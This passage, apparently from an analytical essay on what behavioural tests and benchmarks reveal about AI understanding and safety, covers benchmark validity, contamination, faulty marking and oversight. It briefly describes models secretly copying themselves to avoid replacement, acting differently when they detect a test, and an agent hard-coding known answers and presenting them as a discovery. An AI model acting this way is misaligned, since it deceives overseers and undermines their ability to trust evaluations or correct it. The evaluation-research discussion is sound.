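But the tester's figures of nine in ten and three in ten are guesses, and the second is much harder to justify. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a trained network might reach a correct answer without understanding, so nobody knows how often those ways succeed. Konigsberg's observation that many mechanisms can produce the same output is a reason to doubt any confident estimate of P(B | not U), but it doesn't justify setting the likelihood ratio at one, which is what "no evidence" would mean.

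A convinced follower of Searle has a different reason to ignore the result. If running a program is never enough for understanding, the prior odds that a system understands are zero when all it does is run a program, and they stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. The dispute with such a person is about Searle's argument, so further testing won't help settle it.

### How we judge people and animals

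The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that there is any further fact, beyond patterns of behaviour, that behavioural evidence could miss. His "intentional stance" is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals and working out what it would be rational for it to do. We can predict a chess opponent's moves this way without knowing anything about her neurons. On Dennett's view, if the strategy works reliably and captures patterns that we would otherwise miss, the thing really does have beliefs, in the only sense in which anything has them. Shieber quotes Dennett's description of Turing's test as a "philosophical conversation stopper".

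van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, apply this idea to today's systems. They treat understanding as something that we attribute because the attribution is useful: it lets us ignore complicated machinery and still predict what will happen. So they ask when it would be reasonable to think of a language model in this way. In the chemistry case, "the model understands these reactions" should lead us to expect that it can still answer when the testers remove the four options or describe the apparatus in different words. If it can't, the attribution has failed as a prediction, and on this view it has no other job to do.

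Block's machine poses a difficulty for Dennett's view because the intentional stance would predict its conversation perfectly. A follower of Dennett must therefore either credit the machine with beliefs or set it aside as impossible, and Shieber's figures make the second option defensible.

The other-minds reply does not depend on a theory of what understanding is. Harnad (1991) points out in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that the only way to be sure that another body has a mind would be to be that body, so in practice we all use some form of Turing test on one another. According to Philosophy Talk's *Beyond the Turing Test*, Turing concluded that if conversation persuades you that people have minds, it should persuade you that machines do too.

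With people, however, we have more than talk to go on. Konigsberg's answer was that we share a nervous system and a way of learning words. Van Dijk and colleagues are sympathetic to attributing understanding to machines, but one of their examples shows what this background contributes. A psychologist shows a child a Smarties box that turns out to contain a pencil, then asks what a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. Adults know from their own experience that to answer "Smarties", the child has to keep the friend's false belief apart from her own true one. A language model might give the same answer because of relations between the words in the prompt, and the researchers do not know how much of its performance comes from that. In terms of the formula, our shared biology lowers P(B | not U) for the child by ruling out most other ways of reaching the answer.

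People also make mistakes in familiar patterns. We expect someone who can explain a poem to be able to count the letters in its title. Earlier language models could write a competent essay on a poem and then miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Gilestro explains that models receive text in chunks of several letters rather than as individual letters. He compares the error to our inability to multiply 347 by 892 instantly, which nobody takes as proof that we don't understand multiplication. He is right that the miscount doesn't show a lack of understanding, but it does show that a model can have one ability without another that accompanies it in people. An exam designed for people relies on such abilities going together. Experimenters can check whether models also make unhuman mistakes about the concepts in the exam.

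Animals are the best case for the other-minds reply, because some of them share so little of our biology. Gilestro notes that the octopus lineage separated from ours more than 600 million years ago and that an octopus's nervous system shares almost no structure with a mammal's. Yet we call octopuses intelligent because they solve new problems. This is a strong argument against requiring a human-like brain for intelligence.

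The comparison is less helpful for imitation. The octopus had not learned from millions of written descriptions of opening jars, so copying is not a serious rival explanation of its success. Where rival explanations do exist, animal researchers look for them. In the early twentieth century, a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions they could not answer themselves, and Hans failed. He had been responding to small movements his questioners made unknowingly. Pfungst exposed the error by observing behaviour, in an experiment designed to test a particular suspicion about how Hans got his answers.

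### Two accounts of understanding

People who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether a system understands, because they disagree about what understanding is. In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues offer a way to sort out these disputes. They first frame every such question as whether some system S understands some target T, and ask people to specify both. S might be a bare model, a model with internet access, or a model together with the person who prompts it. T might be the names of chemicals or the reasons some of them explode.

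They then distinguish two main accounts of understanding. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what the system has inside it, such as a representation of how the parts of T depend on one another. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do, regardless of how it works internally.

Their main example involves two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of recorded distances and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION calculates d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance and so gets only 76% right. One imaginary scientist, Dr Benchmark, concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding, because he thinks performance is at least part of what understanding is. Another, Dr Decode, prefers EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and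 distance, and regards test scores as only indirect evidence of whether a program contains such a relation.

An ability-based account can disagree with Dr Benchmark. Suppose that LOOK-UP's table has entries only for whole seconds, and we ask both programs about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION answers about 31 metres and LOOK-UP has no answer. If the ability that matters is handling new cases, this account also favours EQUATION, and the score of 83% was the wrong measurement. Chen and colleagues observe that AI researchers already mostly treat benchmarks as samples of some wider ability.

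Either account can also include extra requirements. One is that the system must have acquired its model or ability through the right kind of contact with T. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has treated a patient called Alex but has never met Alex B., another woman so similar that treating her instead would have left the system in exactly the same state. If we say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B., the difference lies entirely in its past. Another possible requirement is subjective experience, as when a mother tells her teenage daughter, "You don't know what love is yet."

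The value of a behavioural test depends on which of these one accepts:

| What understanding requires | What a good test result contributes |
|---|---|
| The right abilities | A sample of the understanding itself, which may still be too narrow |
| The right internal model | Indirect evidence, stronger when the test rules out other mechanisms |
| The right history as well | Little, because systems with different pasts can behave identically |
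| Experience as well | Very little, because there is no accepted way to measure experience |

The premise that behaviour cannot establish comprehension is therefore false on an ability-based account, apart from the usual difficulty of inferring a general ability from a finite sample. On a model-based account, behaviour can support the claim that a system understands but cannot prove it. The premise is most plausible if understanding requires a particular history or experience. Taipale seems to use "know" in this more demanding sense, since he denies that language models know anything partly because they lack grounding in experience. He could therefore agree with an enthusiast for benchmarks about every score and still deny that the models know anything.

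Millière's case for studying mechanisms fits the model-based account most naturally. He objects to companies that advertise high scores as proof of intelligence, and cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. But a researcher can have reason to look inside a system without accepting the model-based account. Anyone who reads the formula in EQUATION can work out its answer for every value of t, which no finite list of test results would allow. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason why a researcher who cares only about abilities might still study mechanisms.

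They also describe a difficulty for the model-based side. We would hesitate to say that a man understands Newton's law of gravitation if he regularly misapplies it, even if a scan showed that his brain encodes the law. An internal representation counts as understanding only if it affects what the system does, and checking this requires examining behaviour. Methods for finding such representations in language models also work only under limited conditions so far.

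Gilestro makes the fullest recent case for the ability-based side, although he writes about intelligence and sets consciousness aside. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in a wide range of environments, especially new ones. He calls it the mimicry trap when critics define "genuine" intelligence so that a particular group can never qualify, whatever it does. His example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose book of poems appeared in 1773 with a statement from eighteen prominent citizens that she had written it. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed the poems as "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro says Wheatley's situation and AI's are not morally comparable, but he sees the same reasoning in both cases, because the critic has decided in advance that no performance will count.

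Gilestro suggests asking any such critic what evidence would change their mind. The question is fair and exposes a weakness in some of the arguments he examines. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, for example, defines intelligence as requiring the processing of meanings and classifies language models as processing only the form of text. Gilestro objects that this settles the matter by definition. His own definition also relies on stipulation, though it could favour the other side, since it counts any system that succeeds flexibly enough at new tasks as intelligent. Its advantage is that testers can check whether a system meets or fails it.

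He is less convincing when he accuses critics of abandoning the Turing test once models began to pass it. He cites an experiment in which judges took GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people, and a later one in which GPT-4.5 passed Turing's original three-party version. Some critics may have abandoned the test then, but Searle and Block had rejected it as a sufficient condition more than forty years earlier, and Shieber traces the lookup-table objection to a remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956.

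Gilestro also considers the objection that right answers don't count if the system reached them for the wrong reasons. He replies that if the worry is that the model will fail on unfamiliar cases, testers should try it on unfamiliar cases. This is a good answer to a doctor who fears that a diagnostic system has only matched her patient to similar records, since she can test it on combinations of symptoms that no record contains. But Searle would expect the man in the room to get those cases right as well, so the reply doesn't address his objection.

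## What does a benchmark score show about a model?

Even if the dispute about understanding remains unsettled, an overseer has to decide what to do about a model that scored 82% on the chemistry test. The score shows only that the model's answers matched the answer key on 164 of 200 questions. To conclude that the model is dangerous, the overseer has to infer that it knows the relevant chemistry, and then that it could use it to guide a novice through a real procedure. Either inference can be wrong, and the test may also have been marked incorrectly.

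### From answers to an ability, and from an ability to a job

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes the kinds of evidence psychologists use to judge construct validity. A test has content validity if it covers a whole ability instead of just the part that is easiest to mark. The chemistry paper would lack it if all 200 questions were about reactions and none were about obtaining or storing the ingredients. A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside measure, such as how well novices carry out a harmless procedure of similar difficulty with the model's help. The scores should also correlate with scores on related tests but not with scores on unrelated ones. If we could predict every model's chemistry mark from its marks in French literature, the paper would probably be measuring something more general than chemistry.

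Inferring an ability from correct answers assumes that the questions require that ability. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) tested models on physics questions and on subtests of the perceptual and physical skills that the questions seemed to need. Models that passed all the subtests should have done better on the questions, but on two of the question sets they did worse. The paper concludes that models often reach right answers by shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the subtests measured the skills badly.

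In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) doubt that a model's answers on some safety tests show how it would behave as an agent, meaning a model connected to tools that let it act. These tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Similarly, a personality questionnaire is valid only if people who report being outgoing also behave that way. In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it will secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would instead receive a stream of lunch plans, emails and file listings, with the replacement mentioned in one message. It would have to notice the message and work out what it meant, and it could respond by running commands.

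Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open. They think practically all useful safety assessments are currently behavioural, so they object to asking models about behaviour instead of observing it. Even good observation requires assuming that behaviour in the observed situations carries over to others. That assumption could be false if, for instance, a model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

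Tests that imitate a job can also mislead. Caban cites an experiment in which language models played the customers of an online shop and an AI agent served them. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real customers, the simulated ones made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

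Caban proposes that such losses multiply. If a test keeps 70% of the valid signal when somebody writes the tasks, 80% of the remainder when a model simulates the customers, and 75% of that when a judge marks the result, then

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

He calls this a heuristic and does not claim to have proved it. The formula is a useful warning that several small defects can combine into a large one. But validity has no agreed unit, and he could not estimate the third factor for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined.

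### Why an exam that works for people may not work for models

A short exam can stand in for thousands of possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues make this argument formally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might or might not be a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each piece a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and let H be the set of interpretations that people can hold, including mistaken ones. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that

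if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

So anyone who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have the concept right.

Suppose a haiku is any poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and people misunderstand this in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. Two questions are enough to detect these mistakes, because the first group would say that a 5-7-5 poem isn't a haiku and the second would say that a 4-4-4 poem is. But a model that accepts every 5-7-5 poem except those that mention trains could answer both questions correctly and still have the concept wrong. No person makes that mistake, so an exam designed for people wouldn't test for it.

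Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, and they call each case the model gets wrong a potemkin. If L is the set of interpretations that language models can hold, keystone questions are a valid test of models when L equals H or lies inside it. This is an empirical question, so they tested it.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers checked whether it could also use the concept. The classification task asked the model whether something was an example of the concept, the generation task asked it to produce an example that met certain constraints, and the editing task asked it to change an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly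 explained that an ABAB poem rhymes alternate lines. But when asked to complete one, it supplied "soft" where the poem needed a rhyme for "out", although it recognised when asked separately that the two words do not rhyme.

The table gives the failure rates that *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports for concepts the model had defined correctly.

| Model | Classification (doubled) | Generation | Editing |
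|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Classification questions had two possible answers, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to guessing. The overall figure of 0.55 therefore means that models got about 28% of these questions wrong. (The conference version prints 0.44 as the overall figure, but its own rows average 0.55.)

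A second experiment tested whether models have a strange but consistent version of each concept or contradict themselves. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. On a contradiction scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, the average score was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.03.

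The researchers also automated the search for potemkins. When a model answered a question from the MMLU exam correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them and mark the answers. After answering a question about second cousins, Claude wrote one about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly concluded that the two were third cousins, but then marked its answer as incorrect. Across all models, the models marked their own answers incorrectly about 31% of the time, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. The researchers regard this as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, because a model that misunderstands a concept may also approve its own mistakes.

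The sharpest criticism comes from a LessWrong forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*. It points out that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. The researchers did not give people the same tasks, so the contents of H are unknown. The post also objects that doubling makes the failures look larger. That is fair for classification, but the post also halves the error rates for generation and editing, which are about 40% and which the researchers had apparently not doubled.

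Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They simulated a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that it only modestly improved models' performance on further questions. Even the critic thinks that people would probably fail less often than the models did. The experiment shows that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use a concept. The researchers also claim that no human shows this pattern of failure, but they did not make the comparison with people needed to support that claim.

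The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there appears to be no published replication on 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026). Researchers took calculations that a model had solved and altered them so that the usual method no longer applied. The failure rate on the altered calculations fell from 36% for weaker models to 3% for the strongest of nine configurations. Letting a model reason at length reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. On the clearest example of one type of alteration, seven of the nine configurations gave the exact wrong answer that the researchers had predicted from applying the usual method. These tasks differ from defining a haiku, but the results suggest that the gap between knowing a method and knowing when to use it shrinks considerably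 as models improve.

Other gaps have persisted. In *TempoBench* (2025), leading models traced the steps of a process with 75% to 96% accuracy, but at most 66.1% of the causes they named for an outcome were correct. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) placed models in invented worlds with different laws of motion. In 22 of the 30 trials where a model made a mistake, it then overlooked that mistake. Thirty trials is a small sample, but overseers should not rely on a model's check of its own work.

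If potemkin understanding inflated the chemistry score, the laboratory would only have added an unnecessary filter. A hospital that bought a diagnostic system because of inflated exam results, however, would miss diagnoses.

### Leaked questions and faulty marking

Salvaggio largely exempted programming from his doubts because code either runs or doesn't. But a benchmark also needs a sound way to check whether the code does what somebody asked for. In 2026, OpenAI audited two of the best-known coding benchmarks and found serious faults in both.

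SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the surrounding code, and its repair must pass hidden tests. Three engineers checked each problem before the benchmark was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

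Most of these flaws were tests that required a particular solution. In one problem, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a repair that worked under another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems that OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further progress.

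OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the test material during training. This can happen unintentionally, because the problems came from public websites that developers collect for training data. A popular benchmark also tempts developers to train towards it, as Goodhart's law would predict. To test what three other models had memorised, OpenAI had GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the official solution, including line numbers, when given only a problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also recalled solutions. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled a software release in its written reasoning and used it to supply a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for.

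The audit is strong evidence that contamination occurred, but it gives no estimate of how many points contamination added to any model's score. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, and software engineers who reviewed the tasks separately judged 249 to be broken. The reviewers found overly strict tests, unclear or misleading instructions, and tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass.

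These figures imply that some of the passes were unreliable. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, at least 105 did. Some of those repairs may have been good, but the benchmark is poor evidence that they were.

Leaked questions raise a benchmark score and overly strict tests lower it. These errors can partly cancel, so a believable score doesn't show that the marking works. Agent benchmarks can have even more obvious faults. Caban cites a review of ten of them, which found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking test.

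Comparing answers question by question can reveal some faults. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated answers from Qwen3 models of different sizes to pick out questions for review. On one question, the 14-billion-parameter model calculated 300 − 100 = 200 millilitres, and its final choice did not match the answer key in any of 20 attempts. Either the model misread the question every time or the key was wrong. The overall percentage score would not show that this question needed checking.

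### How the scorer's choices change the score

Even with good questions and a correct answer key, a benchmark score depends on what help the testers give the model and what they count as success. Part of that help comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it sees and remembers. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

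The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse previous work. The Provider Adapter cost less as well, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

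News reports, including TNW's, also made a misleading comparison between the 99.9% and the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. On equal terms, the comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Sol's figure is also problematic, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations had tripled its score.

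Each percentage describes a model together with a particular harness, so neither harness gives the true score. This is why Chen and colleagues' advice to specify which system a claim is about applies here. Someone comparing models from several companies needs to use the same harness for all of them. An overseer who wants to know the most that Astra can do should look at the 99.9% score, and one who had tried only the Standard harness would have underestimated Astra.

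The scorer also has to decide how good a result must be. *CUDABeaver* (2026) tests whether models can repair programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 55.5% of tasks when the repaired program only had to work, and on 15.5% when it also had to run at least 1.5 times as fast as a reference version. The stricter rule reduced the gap between the best and worst of the seven models from about 42 percentage points to 10.5, though their order changed comparatively little. A framework that requires safeguards for models scoring above 50% would therefore apply to GPT-5.4 only under the looser rule. American state law leaves the choice of such rules to the developer.

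Many tests now use another language model as the judge, which introduces further errors. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro that had to explain the order in which four substances decompose when heated. The agent already knew the temperatures and wrote them into its program as targets. The resulting model reproduced them to within about 0.1 degrees, and the agent presented this as a mechanism it had discovered. The judge gave it 0.9 out of 1 for reaching the right conclusion. Testers could detect such errors by comparing the judge with other markers, but 26 of the 55 papers on testing agents that Caban surveyed reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between markers. He chose the papers to illustrate known problems, so the proportion may be lower in the field as a whole.

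### What the familiar benchmarks leave out

A benchmark score provides no information about a danger that none of the benchmark's questions concern. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the European Union's list of concerns familiar benchmarks cover. The list comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, and names 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (behavioural tendencies) relevant to systemic risk. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sort them into these categories. Human experts also sorted a sample of 597 questions, and the model's agreement with them was good, at 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

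On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to state falsehoods as fact (hallucination), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could belong to several categories. Only 17 questions in the collection tested knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 tested offensive hacking. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

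These three capabilities are central to what the Code calls loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the Code's definition, which concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Prandi and colleagues assigned 844 questions to this risk, but 813 were in the category of misalignment with human values. Most of these tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, so a model could answer every one correctly and still resist being shut down.

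The study is less comprehensive than its large total suggests. Prandi and colleagues left out benchmarks for coding and mathematics, including SWE-bench, as well as SecureBio, a specialised test that their own survey found both OpenAI and Anthropic use. Their finding of no coverage therefore holds only for six mostly general benchmarks, and Caban overstates it by repeating it as a finding about the entire public corpus. The hallucination figure also overstates how well the benchmarks cover hallucination, since most of it comes from exam questions on which any wrong answer would count as one.

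The study does support a narrower conclusion: a developer could submit excellent results on all six benchmarks without providing any evidence about loss of control. This matters for the law because the AI Act refers to "indicators and benchmarks". Prandi and colleagues therefore describe public benchmarks as insufficient on their own and regard red-teaming by experts as a necessary complement.

### What a sound score still establishes

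If the laboratory has kept its 200 chemistry questions secret, checked the answer key and published its scoring rules, the 82% score supports a prediction about other questions of the same kind. If the 200 are a random sample from a larger collection, the model should score between about 77% and 87% on the whole collection, allowing for ordinary sampling error. Rare failures are much harder to estimate from a sample of this size. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this inference, but they object to extending it from exam questions to other uses of the same knowledge, which are usually what people care about.

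The score also rules out guessing. On questions with four options, a model that guessed would average 50 right out of 200 and would practically never reach 164. If the questions are new, the model cannot have memorised the answers, though it may still have exploited patterns in how the chemists phrase the options.

Scores on different benchmarks are closely related, so one result helps predict others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the scores of newly released models using only data on older models and a few of the new model's own results. For eight models from early 2025, typical errors were between 6.0 and 12.4 points with one known score, and between 0.5 and 3.7 points with ten. This is good evidence that benchmarks measure something stable across many tasks, but it also makes it harder to show that any one of them measures the specific property it is named after.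 Prandi and colleagues cite research which found that general capability often explains high scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer may report progress on safety when its model has only become more capable.

Researchers can test whether benchmark scores predict performance on real work if they have real results to compare the scores with. *RehearsalBench* (2026) measures how well models predict what will happen when a company changes something. It ranked 12 models by their benchmark scores and again by how well they predicted the results of 33 actual changes. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. Without the changes that the models recognised, the correlation was still 0.83.

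The developers set their criteria for agreement before running the benchmark, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. However, they settled on the 33 changes only after they had the benchmark results. The evidence is also weaker than the correlation of 0.92 suggests. The changes came from four sources, and leaving out one of them, a US bank, reduced the correlation to 0.73. With so few cases, the 95% interval extends down to 0.50. A correlation between rankings shows which model is likely to predict best, but a manager deciding whether to act on a forecast also needs to know how often the best model is wrong.

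## Does oversight need understanding, or only dependable behaviour?

Defenders of the standard view argue that because AI systems harm people through what they do, an overseer needs to predict a system's behaviour and limit the damage it can do, but does not need to decide whether it understands anything. Someone can hold this view and still believe that models understand a great deal.

We can make the claim more precise. Let H stand for serious harm, U for "the system understands", and D for a complete description of how the system will behave in every situation it meets. Then

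P(H | D, U) = P(H | D, not U)

An overseer who knew D would gain nothing from learning whether the system understands, but real overseers have only T, the test record. P(H | T, U) may well differ from P(H | T, not U), because a system that understands its task may cope better with situations the testers never tried. The standard view is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about what oversight is for. Careful defenders don't also claim that behavioural evidence is all an overseer needs.

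### The case for testing conduct

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out the standard view in detail in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. They noted that safety rules for food, drugs, airliners and cars all rely on tools for assessing new products, and proposed that model tests should do the same for AI. They were mainly concerned with extreme risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

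They test what a model can do and whether it is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. They also suggest a cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. Under this rule, the chemistry laboratory can act as soon as it knows what its model can do, without having to establish what the model would do unprompted, let alone what it understands.

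Their list of dangerous capabilities includes one that sounds mental, "situational awareness", which they describe partly as a model's knowing that it is a model. They consider it dangerous because a model that can tell a test from real use can behave differently in each. An overseer can look for that difference in behaviour without deciding whether the model knows anything in Taipale's more demanding sense.

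Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to inform decisions throughout a model's life. A developer would test smaller models before a large training run, repeat the tests during the run, and pause if the results were worrying. It would then release the model gradually as evidence of safety accumulated. After release, it would monitor the model's inputs and outputs, write new tests for unexpected behaviour, and withdraw the model if necessary.

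They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, warned that people might trust the results too much, and recommended studying models' internal workings as well. Testers can also underestimate a model. In one of their examples, GPT-3, an early large language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance.

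*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends benchmarks on similar grounds, since nobody can test a system on every possible input. Few people need a model to sort pictures into the particular categories of the image benchmark ImageNet, but researchers have taken a high score on it as evidence that a model can handle other images too.

The main testing bodies also focus on behaviour. Before GPT-4 and Claude were widely released, ARC Evals, which later became the independent organisation METR, tested whether they could spread copies of themselves. METR now also estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

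### Medicines that nobody could explain

For 72 years, doctors judged aspirin by its effects on the people who took it, without knowing how it worked. According to DPMA's *Aspirin*, a history by the German patent office, the brand name was registered in 1899 and the first clinical study was published that year. John Vane discovered in 1971 that aspirin blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, which, as *The mechanism of action of aspirin* explains, cause inflammation, swelling, pain and fever.

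Heinrich Dreser, who ran pharmacology at Bayer, long preferred Heroin, another new drug from the same laboratory, because it supposedly had fewer side effects, and Bayer sold it as a cough medicine. Nobody at the time knew how either drug worked, and only experience with patients showed which was safer to sell. Not knowing how a drug works is tolerable only if somebody tests it properly and keeps monitoring it afterwards.

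Drug regulators today sometimes approve drugs without knowing how they work. Aspirin can't show this, because it went on sale long before modern drug regulation, but more recent approvals do. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classified the new drugs that American and European regulators approved between 2013 and 2023. The mechanism was unclear for 49 of the 583 American approvals (8.4%) and 12 of the 424 European ones (2.8%). Such drugs are the exception, whereas nobody can explain how any of the large language models on the market work.

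In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used cases like aspirin to defend medical AI tools that work as black boxes, meaning nobody can follow how they reach their outputs. London holds that medicine is a less complete science than structural engineering, so we should not expect doctors always to know why a treatment works. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, and researchers still can't explain its effect. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of such tools, treats London's argument as the best objection to its position.

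London also argues that trials have often shown medical theories to be wrong. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because their theory implied that this would stop the cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. If a plausible explanation can do that much harm, it is a poor reason to choose an explainable tool over a more accurate one, because the less accurate tool will miss more disease.

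London attaches conditions to his argument. Regulators should limit each tool to tasks on which somebody has shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Developers should test it on data from varied settings and compare it with current practice in trials that measure what happens to patients. Hospitals should then keep auditing it. A system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina can meet these conditions, but a general-purpose chatbot would struggle to, because it has no list of approved uses and people constantly give it tasks that nobody has tested. London's argument therefore supports the retina system much better than it supports the general release of the chemistry laboratory's model.

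*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on this dispute and finds neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Some of London's critics object that results from drug trials generalise to ordinary patients better than results from trials of AI tools. They cite a model that outperformed eye specialists during training but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Another critic points out that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows her own reasons, and could decide against it if the trials had included very few people of her patient's age or ethnicity.

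Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare her patient with the people in an AI tool's training data. They attribute failures in new hospitals to the quality of the tool and its data, which developers can disclose without explaining each output. They are right that an explainable tool could also fail in a new hospital. But a doctor can only compare what somebody recorded, which usually includes age and ethnicity but probably not the lighting in the examination room.

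### Does a test need a theory behind it?

Stanovsky and colleagues reject the comparison with drugs and cars. They argue that a test result tells us about untested cases only if a causal theory connects the two. Their simplified example for cars is Newton's second law:

F = m × a

A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, because the deceleration is smaller and so is the force. For drugs, they use dosing by weight:

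dose = patient's weight × dose per kilogram

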